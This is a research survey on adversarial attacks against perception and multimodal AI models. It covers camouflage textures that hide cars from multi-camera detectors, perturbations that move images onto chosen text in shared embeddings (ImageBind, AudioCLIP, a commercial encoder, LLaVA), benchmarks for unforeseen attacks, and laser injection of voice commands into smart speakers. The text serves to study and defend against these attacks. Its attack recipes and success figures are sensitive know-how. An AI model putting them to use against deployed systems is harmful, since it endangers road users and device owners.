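The optimised patch almost stopped working at 45 degrees, although the researchers had applied random transformations while optimising it. However, they had made it for a different network, so it was already weak and corrupted only about 20% of its area in ordinary road tests. A flat pattern that works up to 30 degrees to either side can mislead only one of the five cameras, while one that works up to 45 degrees, as the repeated pattern did, can mislead two.

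The texture by Zhao and colleagues removes much of this advantage. In simulated tests from twelve directions around the car, between 5.0% and 6.5% of the car's pixels still stood out from the background, compared with 61% to 66% for an ordinary car and 46% to 59% for the flat patches. The attacker has to cover the whole car instead of one panel, but the same texture works from every side. Each test used one stereo pair, not five cameras together, and the physical version was a 1:30 scale model car.

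A simple model gives an idea of how much five views could add to the cost. Suppose each of $k$ cameras has a detector that adds up its inputs, and the attacker must shift every total by an amount that would take a pattern of size $t$ for one camera alone. Let $\rho$ be the similarity between the patterns that work best against any two cameras, from 1 for identical patterns to 0 for unrelated ones. The smallest pattern that misleads all $k$ then has a Euclidean size of

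$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

For five cameras, the attacker needs a change of size $t$ if the cameras' best patterns are identical, $1.29\,t$ if $\rho$ is 0.5, and $2.24\,t$ if the patterns are unrelated. If the patterns conflict, $\rho$ is negative and the required change grows further, until at $-0.25$ no pattern can mislead all five cameras. The patterns are unrelated when each camera sees a different side of the car. But if the budget limits the change at each point of the surface, the attacker then has to paint more of the car but does not need a stronger change at any point.

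The attacker's goal also matters. Zhao and colleagues also made textures that cause a car to appear too close. Suppose two stereo pairs face each other with the car midway between them, 20 metres from each, and both measure 10 metres. The two measurements place the car at points 20 metres apart, so a system that compares them can detect the contradiction. If the texture hides the car instead, both pairs detect no car and their results agree. Widely spaced views should therefore protect better against a displaced object than against a hidden one, though neither experiment tested this. Research on attacks is moving towards many views at once. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) combines images of a vehicle rendered from several viewpoints with a search aimed directly at the features in the bird's-eye-view grid.

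## Models that map images, sound and text into one shared representation

In the detectors described so far, several sensors observe the same stretch of road. Other multimodal models accept many kinds of input but often use only one at a time. ImageBind, a publicly available model, accepts six kinds, including photographs, thermal images, sound and text, and converts each into the same sort of vector (a list of numbers). Software built on it can compare these vectors to label a photograph or find a recording that fits a caption. If somebody submits only a photograph, the software has only that photograph's vector as evidence, and the model's ability to accept other kinds of input does not provide a check on it.

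### How training lines up the vectors

Such a model has a separate encoder for each modality, and its training data are pairs that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Contrastive training takes a batch of $n$ pairs and pushes each photograph's vector $u_i$ towards its own caption $v_i$ and away from the other captions. A common form of the loss is

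$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\cos(u_i,v_j)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant that controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, point out that this can also line up modalities that never appeared together in training. If a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking both end up near the word "dog", they also end up near each other.

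The loss rewards a photograph for being closer to its own caption than to the others, but it does not require the two to be very close. In ImageBind, the measured similarity averaged 0.29 between a photograph and its correct label and 0.09 between a photograph and a random label. With those values, ten captions and $T = 0.02$, the fraction in the formula is 0.9996, so further training would change little. The photograph and its caption are still 73 degrees apart, compared with 85 degrees for a random caption. An attacker can therefore look for an altered photograph whose vector is much closer to a false caption than any ordinary photograph is to its true one.

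### Moving an image next to an unrelated text

The attacker chooses a photograph $x$ and a target text $t$, and searches for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\left(E_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\,E_{\text{text}}(t)\right)$$

$E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders, and $\epsilon$ is the most that each pixel can change. An attacker can run this search with PGD, using the similarity in place of the loss. The attacker needs no information about the software that will later use the vector.

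Suppose each vector contains only two numbers, and a photograph of a pedestrian has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The photograph has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and changing any pixel in the right direction shifts the vector by (−0.01, +0.01) per unit of brightness. An attacker changes every pixel in the right direction by 0.003, which is less than one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Together, these changes shift the vector by (−0.3, +0.3), to (0.5, 0.9).

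| Compared with | Vector | Similarity to original photograph | Similarity to altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text "a pedestrian" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Text "an empty road" | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Sound of footsteps | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Sound of wind | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The attacker aimed only at the text "an empty road", but the photograph now also matches the wind better than the footsteps. Programs that write captions or look up sounds would start from the wrong vector. If a later component $g$ receives only the vector, and an altered image $x+\delta$ has the same vector as another image $x'$, then $g(E_{\text{image}}(x+\delta)) = g(E_{\text{image}}(x'))$, however good $g$ is. Real attacks only bring the vectors close together, so researchers have to measure how much of the error reaches each later task.

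### Attacks on jointly trained encoders

Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which handles images, sound and text. They randomly assigned a false label to each of 100 photographs and ran 7,500 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with full access to the encoder. The table shows how often the false label ranked first and the average similarity between the photograph and that label.

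| Largest change per pixel | ImageBind: success | Similarity | AudioCLIP: success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

On the unaltered photographs, ImageBind put the correct label first only 67% of the time, and AudioCLIP 27%. An attacker who could change each pixel by one brightness level (1/255) therefore got a chosen false label more often than an ordinary user got the correct one. Attacks on thermal images needed larger changes. With only two possible labels, ImageBind mislabelled 32% of the unaltered thermal images, 39% at 1/255 and 100% at 8/255.

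The attack also caused errors in programs that the attacker had not used in the search. When the researchers passed the vectors of photographs altered at 16/255 to an image generator, a separate classifier assigned 64% of the resulting pictures to the false label and none to the original one. They also altered thermal images to move their vectors towards that of the text "A criminal with a gun", and had a language model describe them. About two-thirds of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered images. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), which proposes a defence, calls the attack task-agnostic because it acts on the shared space rather than on any particular task.

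Black-box attacks often worked too. The researchers submitted up to 100,000 versions of each image, compared the resulting vectors, and reached 98% success on ImageBind and 100% on AudioCLIP at 16/255. Against Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon, they started from images designed to fool public encoders and succeeded for 42% of 50 images, for about a dollar per image. Without any queries to Titan, only 3% of those images worked. Images made for ImageBind never fooled AudioCLIP. Images made to fool two public encoders at once succeeded 90% of the time on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, but images made for other encoders did not fool the finished version. Keeping an encoder private therefore gives some protection, mainly if its design differs from the public ones and its owner limits queries.

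### How far one altered image carries over

An image whose vector matches one sentence may not match a similar sentence. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that an image aimed at "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for that exact search query but much lower for "A walking elephant". Real attackers rarely know the wording a user will choose, so the researchers maximised each image's average similarity to 10 or 50 different wordings, then tested the images on wordings they had not used to make them.

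The results below are averages over ImageBind and two similar models, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, with image changes of up to 8/255. In the retrieval test, the attack succeeded if the altered image ranked first for a query about the target. The last two columns show results with a detector that removes images whose vectors look unusual compared with those of other images.

| Search aimed at | Classification | Retrieval | Classification, with detector | Retrieval, with detector |
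|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 93.2% | 46.5% | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| Many wordings | 98.3% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 61.8% |

To get past the detector, the many-wordings attack also kept the image's vector near those of ordinary images. This limits the attack, because even matching images and texts usually lie some distance apart in the shared space. If the average image and the average text about elephants are a distance $d$ apart, and the detector removes any image more than $r$ from the average image, then no altered image that gets through can come closer than $d-r$ to the average text. The detector made the attack less successful, but by much less than the results for the one-wording attack would suggest.

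One altered image can also spoil many searches. When altered images made up 1% of a searchable collection, the share of queries that returned the correct image first fell from 41.0% to 20.0% with ImageBind and from 39.6% to 12.3% with LanguageBind, but only from 37.5% to 32.8% with One-PEACE.

The error carried over much less well to a modality that the attacker had not used. The researchers searched with images and text, then tested whether the altered images matched sounds of the target, such as barking for a dog. The attack succeeded in 11% to 18% of classification cases, depending on the model. In retrieval, it succeeded in 9% of cases with ImageBind, 20% with One-PEACE and 40% with LanguageBind. The two-dimensional example overstates this transfer because it places the sounds close to their texts. Zhang, Jha and colleagues measured an average similarity in ImageBind of only 0.11 between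 a sound and its own label, compared with 0.01 for a random label. An image moved exactly onto the label's vector would match the sound no better than the label does.

The modality the attacker alters matters too. With the many-wordings method, altered sounds led to the chosen false label in 100% of cases, but altered sentences did so in only 37%, with up to a tenth of the text changed. The attacker can adjust a sound wave by tiny amounts, whereas each change to a sentence has to replace one piece of text with another. (The budgets for sound and text are not comparable.)

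In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) report similar carry-over in language models that accept images. In one study they cite, altered images stayed effective across prompts and tasks even when the attacker did not know the user's question. In another, a single patch worked on several models and tasks. They attribute this to the shared representation, which has to serve every prompt and task and so gives attackers one target for all of them. Because these are examples of successful attacks, they show that carry-over is possible but reveal little about how often it fails. Of the 65 works that the survey characterises in detail, 58 involve images or video and only nine involve sound, which leaves little evidence about language models that combine three or more modalities.

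### Can a robust image encoder repair the damage?

LLaVA, an open multimodal language model, first passes an image through an encoder. A small trained layer then converts the resulting vectors into the kind that the language component uses for words, and the language component writes its answer from these and the user's question. Its training loss for an image $x$, a question $p$ and a correct answer made up of the words $y_1,\dots,y_m$ is

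$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P\left(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x,\,p\right)$$

An attacker changes $x$ to maximize $L$. The gradient passes through the whole model, but the altered pixels can affect the answer only through the image vectors. This suggests repairing the encoder first.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested robustness with 500 images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's phrases match those in human-written captions and can exceed 100. Their strongest attack had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. It used several correct captions or answers to guide the search, then attacked the images that had withstood the first attempt again with more precise arithmetic.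 The starting point was CLIP, a widely used image-text encoder.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP retrained on attacked images, kept close to its original vectors (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Trained on attacked images with class labels (ViT-B/16) | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
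| Trained on attacked web images with captions (AdvXLCLIP-L) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Replacing the encoder raised the caption score under attack from 1.1 to 41.6 and lowered the clean score by only about four points. This strongly supports the reply that a robust encoder repairs much of the damage. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the standard CLIP encoder, so a larger network cannot explain the gain. Malik and colleagues argue that training on images together with text made the difference, and that scale alone is not enough. Their evidence for this claim is weaker, because the encoder trained on class labels was smaller and had seen far less data.

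Adversarial training of the rest of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, it cut the caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack near zero. This would be expected if the encoder represents attacked images as different images, because the language component then has to be trained to produce correct captions from misleading vectors. Prompts warning that the image might be altered also made little difference without a robust encoder.

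Even so, the best model in the table lost more than half of its caption score under attack, and its accuracy on questions fell from 49.4% to 30.2%. A better search could lower these scores further. With the same limit of 8/255, the model's caption score was 65.3 under a simpler attack that used only one correct caption and 43.5 under the stronger attack.

The protection also depends on the perturbation budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked a smaller CLIP encoder that had been adversarially trained in a different way. On one dataset, their attack produced the chosen false label in 22.5% of cases with a budget of 8/255, 78% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. These figures do not apply directly to AdvXLCLIP-L, but they show how quickly a hardened encoder can fail once the attacker exceeds the limit that looked safe. All these attacks made small changes across a whole digital image, so a printed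 patch could be an unforeseen attack for an encoder trained this way.

A repair that needs less computation is to add random noise to the image before the encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this raised the scores of LLaVA with standard CLIP under attack from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models, and had little effect on clean images. The noise partly disrupts the attacker's pattern, which depends on precise pixel values. The gain persisted when the attacker averaged the search over many noisy copies, but the researchers do not claim that it would hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

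Models that control robots often use similar image encoders but output movements instead of words. None of the experiments above included a robot, and a caption score cannot be converted into a rate of wrong movements. A robot takes new pictures as it moves, which may let it correct a brief error. Extra cameras could also help, but as in cars, they share a weakness if all their images go through the same encoder.

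## What it means for an attack to be unanticipated, and how this is tested

An attack is unanticipated if it falls outside the threat model, which describes the attacks the designers planned for. An attacker can depart from the threat model in different ways, which require different tests.

### What a threat model specifies

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the changes the attacker can make. For the car that has to detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, designers might assume this attacker:

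- Goal: hide one pedestrian, not lower the detector's overall score.
- Knowledge: full details of the camera's detector, but not of the fusion rule.
- Access: objects near the road, but not the car, its software or its training data.
- Allowed changes: one printed sheet of up to a square metre, with any pattern.

A real attacker can break any of these assumptions. The theory mostly concerns the assumption about allowed changes, which is the easiest to express mathematically. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) write $S(x)$ for the set of altered inputs that the defender trains against and $T(x)$ for the set that the attacker can actually use. If $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$, the attacker is foreseen, and the loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss over $S(x)$. If $T(x)$ contains all of $S(x)$ and other inputs too, the attacker is unforeseen,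 and the loss can be higher by an unknown amount.

This definition puts an attack with a slightly larger budget in the same class as an entirely new kind of attack. It also leaves out an attacker who stays within $S(x)$ but searches it better than the designers did. Separating four cases helps with testing.

### Four ways to surprise a designer

The attacker may use a stronger version of a known attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained a network on CIFAR10 photographs to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. It classified 47.5% of images correctly under that attack, but only 28.1% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 12/255. An attack can also be stronger because it searches better within the same limit. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner in 2017 showed many proposed defences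 to be ineffective. The designers of those defences may have had the right threat model but overestimated how well their models met it.

The attacker may instead redesign a known attack around the defence, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did to get past the detector of unusual vectors. A test must let the attacker do this. *IPG* (2025), which proposes a way to generate varied patches for training object detectors, compares testing a retrained detector on the patches used in training with testing it against a new attack on the finished detector. Only the new attack can show whether the detector learned to resist patches in general or only the ones used in training.

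A kind of attack absent from training can do far more damage than a larger change of a kind used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained another network against changes of limited Euclidean size, and it classified 66.7% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker could also warp the image slightly, by moving pixels instead of changing their brightness, accuracy fell to 0.8%.

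Finally, the attack may come by a route that nobody modelled. A designer who considers only altered inputs may overlook the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that adversarial training can harden a classifier against altered inputs without detecting a backdoor, a weakness an attacker plants by corrupting some of the training examples. The route can also be physical, such as laser light that a microphone registers as sound.

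The remedies differ. Training with a larger budget can help against a stronger attack, and testing only after the defence is final can expose an adapted one. Neither helps much if the attacker warps the image when the designer has considered only changes in brightness, or if the attacker never touches the input at all. Which case an attack belongs to also depends on the defender, because warping is no longer a new kind of attack for a network that has trained on it.

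### What the defender knows, and when

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe defence as a game. The defender chooses a training method, then the attacker chooses an attack and may use knowledge of that method to do so. The defender wins if the model's error stays below one limit on attacked inputs and another on ordinary inputs. Because the attacker moves second, a test that uses only attacks computed before the defence existed does not follow these rules.

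They distinguish five settings:

| Setting | The attacker uses | The defender can use |
|---|---|---|
| Single attack | one kind of attack | knowledge of that kind |
| Several known attacks | a fixed list of kinds | knowledge of the whole list |
| Unforeseen attacks | kinds not considered in the design | knowledge of other kinds only |
| Continual adaptation | new kinds over time | a description of each new kind, once discovered, to update the model |
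| Resilience | new kinds over time | only the altered inputs that reach the running system |

The last two settings add time to the definition of success. The model must keep its error below a limit $\delta_k$ on known attacks. On a new attack, its error may rise to a higher limit $\delta_u$, but must return to $\delta_k$ within a period $\Delta t$. For example, a company might accept 10% errors on known attacks and 40% on a new one for a week. Resilience is harder than continual adaptation because the running system receives altered inputs without the correct answers or the original images, and an attacker can feed it inputs that spoil the update.

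Dai, Xiang and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for resilience because no fixed model is likely to withstand every present and future attack. Their main evidence is that the best defence in an earlier comparison, *MultiRobustBench* (2023), was right only 3.3% of the time under the worst attack, though the comparison found decent average robustness. These results don't prove that a better fixed model is impossible.

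The value of a quick recovery depends on how much harm an error causes. The position paper's examples include social media filters and face authentication, where an operator can often undo the damage from an early successful attack. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the harm may be irreversible. For cars, performance before the update therefore matters most, and tests of unforeseen attacks try to measure it.

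### A benchmark with attacks left out of training

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a test for image classifiers and expanded it in a 2023 revision. The benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and includes 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight attacks count towards the score, and the others are for tuning defences and for more complete tests.

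Each attack adds a recognisable pattern or distortion and then searches for its most harmful form. The "wood" attack overlays rings like wood grain. It starts from the formula $\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the position in the image, and uses PGD to adjust the inputs to this formula until the classifier errs. Other attacks adjust the brightness of individual snowflakes, the colours of horizontal bars, or the coarseness of blocks of pixels. The budget limits how far the search can adjust the pattern rather than the pixels, so the pixels may change a lot. A study checked that people could still recognise the images at the attack strength used for the main results.

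The attacker has full access to the model. The defender may not train on the test attacks, and must let the attacker compute gradients, because earlier work had shown that hiding them gives no real protection. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. With $\text{Acc}(A)$ for the share of images classified correctly under attack $A$:

$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A)$$

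The search makes a large difference. Without it, the same patterns harmed the classifiers only moderately, about as much as ordinary image corruption does.

In the table, "pixel attack" means the standard attack in which every pixel can change by up to 4/255.

| Model | Clean | Pixel attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against a limit on each pixel (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
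| ResNet-50, trained against a limit on Euclidean size (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained against a limit on each pixel (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

(For DINOv2 under the pixel attack, the paper gives 15.3% in one place and 27.7% in another.)

Training against small pixel changes helped only partly against the unforeseen attacks. It raised ResNet-50's score on them from 1.6% to between 10% and 14%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by at least 20 points. Resistance to the pixel attack also poorly predicted how models ranked on the unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large failed on every image under the pixel attack, yet scored higher on the unforeseen attacks than either of the adversarially trained ResNets.

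Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training against attacks limited in Euclidean size as the stronger baseline, because the resulting model scored 13.9% and the alternative scored 10.0%. One attack, which makes small changes to the image in the compressed form used by JPEG files, accounts for the whole difference. Under that attack, the Euclidean-trained model scored 39.7% and the other scored 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, they scored 10.2% and 10.4%. Euclidean training probably helped against the JPEG attack because that attack resembles the one used in training. On CIFAR10, Euclidean training led by about four points, but the lead disappeared with a training set a thousand times larger.

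Several other measures helped. The best model in the table, DINOv2, learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. On the CIFAR10 version of the benchmark, PixMix, which mixes training pictures with artificial patterns, scored 15.0% alone, adversarial training scored 37.3% alone, and the two together scored 45.1%. Training against several kinds of small pixel change at once reached 51.1%. The paper compares that figure with 21.4% for the best ordinary adversarial training, but elsewhere it reports over 40% for such models on the same benchmark, so the real gain may be much smaller.

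Another approach limits changes by how different two images look to a person, as estimated by a neural network. On a smaller version of ImageNet, this approach raised the score from 22.6% to 26.2%. Adding the penalty that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal derived from their theory raised the score to 29.5%.

### When robustness carries over to another attack

The theory divides a classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a second part that turns the features into an answer. The variation of $h$ over a set of allowed inputs $N(x)$ is the greatest distance between the features of any two of them, averaged over the data:

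$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

Let $L_S$ be the average worst-case loss over the modelled set $S$, and $L_T$ the same for the real set $T$. The unaltered input $x$ belongs to both sets, so $L_S$ is at least as large as the ordinary loss on $x$. Moving from $x$ to the most harmful input in $T(x)$ shifts the features by no more than the variation over $T$. If each unit of shift in the features changes the loss by at most $M$, then

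$$L_T - L_S \le M\,V(h,T)$$

The designer cannot calculate $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. The condition for robustness to carry over is therefore that the known variation limits the unknown one. There has to be an increasing function $s$, equal to zero at zero and approaching zero there, such that

$$V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$$

for every feature extractor that training could produce. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal call $s$ an expansion function. If it exists, making the features steadier under the known attack also reduces the limit on the extra loss under the unknown one.

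With linear features, doubling the budget doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$. The paper proves that a linear $s$ also exists between different ways of limiting the size of a change, if the features are linear and not vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. The condition fails when the designer trains only on unaltered inputs, because the variation over $S$ is then zero for every extractor and gives no information about how far an attack could shift the features.

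The same thing can happen when a designer models attacks on only one of two sensors. Suppose a fused feature is $h = w_C\,c + w_L\,l$, where $c$ comes from the camera and $l$ from the LiDAR. The designer trains against changes to $c$ of up to 0.1 in either direction, but the real attacker can change both inputs by that much. The two variations are

$$V(h,S)=0.2\,|w_C| \qquad V(h,T)=0.2\,(|w_C|+|w_L|)$$

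With weights of 1 for the camera and 5 for the LiDAR, the known variation is 0.2 and the real variation is 1.2. If training lowers the camera's weight to 0.1, the known variation falls to 0.02, but the real variation falls only to 1.02. No expansion function exists, because the known variation can shrink to zero while the LiDAR still contributes 1 to the real variation. The condition would hold if the design kept the LiDAR's weight below a fixed multiple of the camera's. With a multiple of five, the real variation could never exceed six times the known variation.

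To apply the theory, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal added the variation over $S$ to the loss during adversarial training. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. Its last column counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tested, including larger pixel changes, warping and colour changes.

| Trained against a limit on | Penalty | Clean | Known attack | With warping added | All attacks |
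|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean size | no | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Euclidean size | yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| Each pixel | no | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Each pixel | yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty clearly helped against warping, which was not used in training. But an attacker who chose the right attack for each image could still defeat the classifier on almost nine images in ten. According to the paper, the bound can also be too loose to predict the loss, and nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general. A linear expansion function fitted measurements on hundreds of trained networks, but only between different limits on small pixel changes.

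### Averages, worst cases and the length of the list

UA2 is an average over attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to choose at random. For a list of attacks $K$, worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in $K$. It can never exceed the accuracy under the single most harmful attack. (Dai, Xiang and colleagues also define a stricter score, in which the attacker can apply several attacks to the same image in succession.)

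In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR10 against changes of limited Euclidean size and tested it on twelve attacks, including the eight in the UA2 score. It classified 80.3% of the images correctly under one attack and 0.8% under another. Its average accuracy was 44.25%, but its worst-case accuracy was only 0.10%.

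Penalising the distance between the network's outputs for an original image and for its attacked version reduced the problem, raising worst-case accuracy over the twelve attacks to 5.9%. A stronger version of the same penalty raised worst-case accuracy over just four attacks from 1.2% to 31.3%. The two experiments differ, but testing on only four attacks could easily have made the defence look much better than it was.

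Their theory drops the assumption that the real attacker can do everything in the modelled set. The difference in loss between any two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances each can shift the outputs, plus a term for sampling error. This covers more cases, but the designer still cannot calculate the distance for an attack that nobody has described.

Many newer papers report success against "unseen" attacks, but the word often has a narrow meaning. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the unseen attacks are small pixel changes measured differently from those used in training. In *MAPE* (2026), the attacker develops the attack on a different substitute network than the defender expected. Even this change markedly weakened most of the other defences in the comparison. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains and tests detectors of attacked images on different attacks from the same set of four known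 ones.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains a detector on two attacks and reports 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy on four others. This is good evidence that some attacks leave similar traces. But one older detector in the same comparison reached 89.5% to 94.5%, so these four may not be very hard to detect. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) concludes that gains in resisting diverse attacks, as opposed to detecting them, remain limited whether researchers train on several attacks, change the training objective, enlarge the model or combine models.

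### What a score implies about attacks nobody has listed

Once an attack is in a public benchmark, designers can prepare for it, and Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues showed that they can do so quickly. Their first network was right on only 2.1% of images under the warping attack. After less than three hours of further training on that attack, it was right on 54.5%, while its accuracy under the original attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Because the network had now trained on warping, its new warping score no longer measured how it would handle an unanticipated attack.

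ImageNet-UA forbids training on its test attacks, but a designer can still try twenty versions of a defence against them and publish the one with the highest score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) recognised a similar risk in the fixed set of attacks used by *RobustBench*, their public ranking of defences, so they invited outside researchers to submit results from attacks adapted to each defence. A better test would use an attack that somebody else invents after the designer has finished, although each new attack can be used this way only once.

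A high score proves much less than a low one, which shows a weakness whether or not the designers prepared for the attacks. A classifier could answer correctly on every input the listed attacks can produce and wrongly on all other altered inputs. It would score perfectly, but any attack that could produce one of those other inputs would defeat it. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, such as an expansion function that links the listed attacks to the unlisted one.

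A weaker conclusion is possible if the listed attacks are a random sample of all the attacks that matter. If a system withstands all eight attacks in such a sample, then with 95% confidence, less than about 31% of all kinds of attack would defeat it. For 19 attacks the limit is about 15%, which is still little protection against an attacker who needs only one kind that works. This reasoning does not apply to ImageNet-UA, because its attacks are not a random sample. Kaufmann and colleagues designed attacks that a gradient search could optimise, then chose eight for diversity and effectiveness. All eight alter a digital image, so a score on this benchmark is not evidence about robustness to corrupted training data or to a signal that interferes with the sensor itself.

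A good score is some reason to prefer one defence over another, especially if the likely attacks resemble those tested, but it is not the probability of surviving an attack nobody has thought of.

The unforeseen-attack tests cited here all use images alone, so they don't measure how a system with camera, LiDAR and radar would handle a kind of attack missing from its training. Other researchers may have run such a test. It would be much larger than an image-only test. With four kinds of attack for each of three sensors, and the option of leaving a sensor untouched, there are 124 combinations. Researchers would have to decide which to leave out of training, and a system trained against every kind of attack on each sensor separately might still fail when an attacker combined them.

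## Physical signals that sensor designs did not account for

Some attacks affect a sensor through a physical signal it was never meant to measure, unlike a printed patch, which misleads a camera through light. Sound can blur a camera's image, light can add words to a microphone's recording, and radio waves can erase part of a LiDAR's point cloud. A threat model that considers only altered pixels or points omits these attacks.

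### From a physical quantity to a number

In a small microphone, sound bends a thin membrane, and a chip turns the bending into a voltage. The part that converts the physical quantity into an electrical signal is called the transducer. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a converter measures it at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a digital value. Software such as a speech recogniser receives only these values. A simple model of the whole path is

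$$v = \text{round}\left(g\,(a\,s + b\,u + e)\right)$$

- $s$ is the quantity the sensor should measure, and $a$ is the transducer's sensitivity to it.
- $u$ is another physical quantity that also affects the transducer, with sensitivity $b$.
- $e$ is any voltage that the wiring picks up before the amplifier.
- $g$ is the amplification, and $v$ is the digital value.

Designers usually treat $b\,u$ and $e$ as small random errors. Suppose $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0.001, and $u$ is normally about 1. Then $b\,u$ is about 0.001, too small to distinguish from the noise. An attacker who raises $u$ to 1,000 adds as much to the output as a real signal of size 1.

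If a real signal and an injected one produce the same values of $v$, no model that reads only $v$ can tell them apart, however its developers trained it. A speech recogniser that correctly transcribes an injected command is working as intended, even though the assumption that somebody spoke is false.

An attacker can also overload the amplifier. If the injected and real signals together exceed its range, the output stays at its maximum and the real signal is lost. Measuring the signal at intervals can also help an attacker, because it can make a fast disturbance look like a slow one, much as a spinning wheel on film can appear to turn slowly backwards.

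### Light that a microphone registers as sound

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser beam at a microphone and varied the beam's brightness to match a recorded voice command. All 17 devices they tested, including smart speakers, phones, tablets and a thermostat, accepted commands. An attack normally counted as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. The longest attack distance was 110 metres, the full length of the available corridor. In another test, the beam reached a smart speaker 75 metres away in a different building, through a closed double-glazed window.

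To find out why this works, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed the light at its chip and its membrane separately. Light on the chip produced a strong signal, which disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque resin. Light on the membrane also produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate. A designer who knew about only one of these effects could fix it and leave the other in place.

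The attack also defeats the assumption that walls and closed windows keep strangers too far away to give a smart speaker commands. Because of this assumption, smart speakers typically accept commands from any voice they pick up. The speakers tested accepted commands from unfamiliar voices, including commands to unlock a door, though some locks also required a PIN.

Every device had several microphones, but this did not stop the attack. The beam hit only one microphone, and none of the devices checked whether the others picked up the same signal. Sound from a person in the room reaches all the microphones, so comparing their signals could reveal a narrow beam. An attacker could defeat this check with a beam wide enough to cover all the microphones at once.

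### Sound that blurs a camera's image

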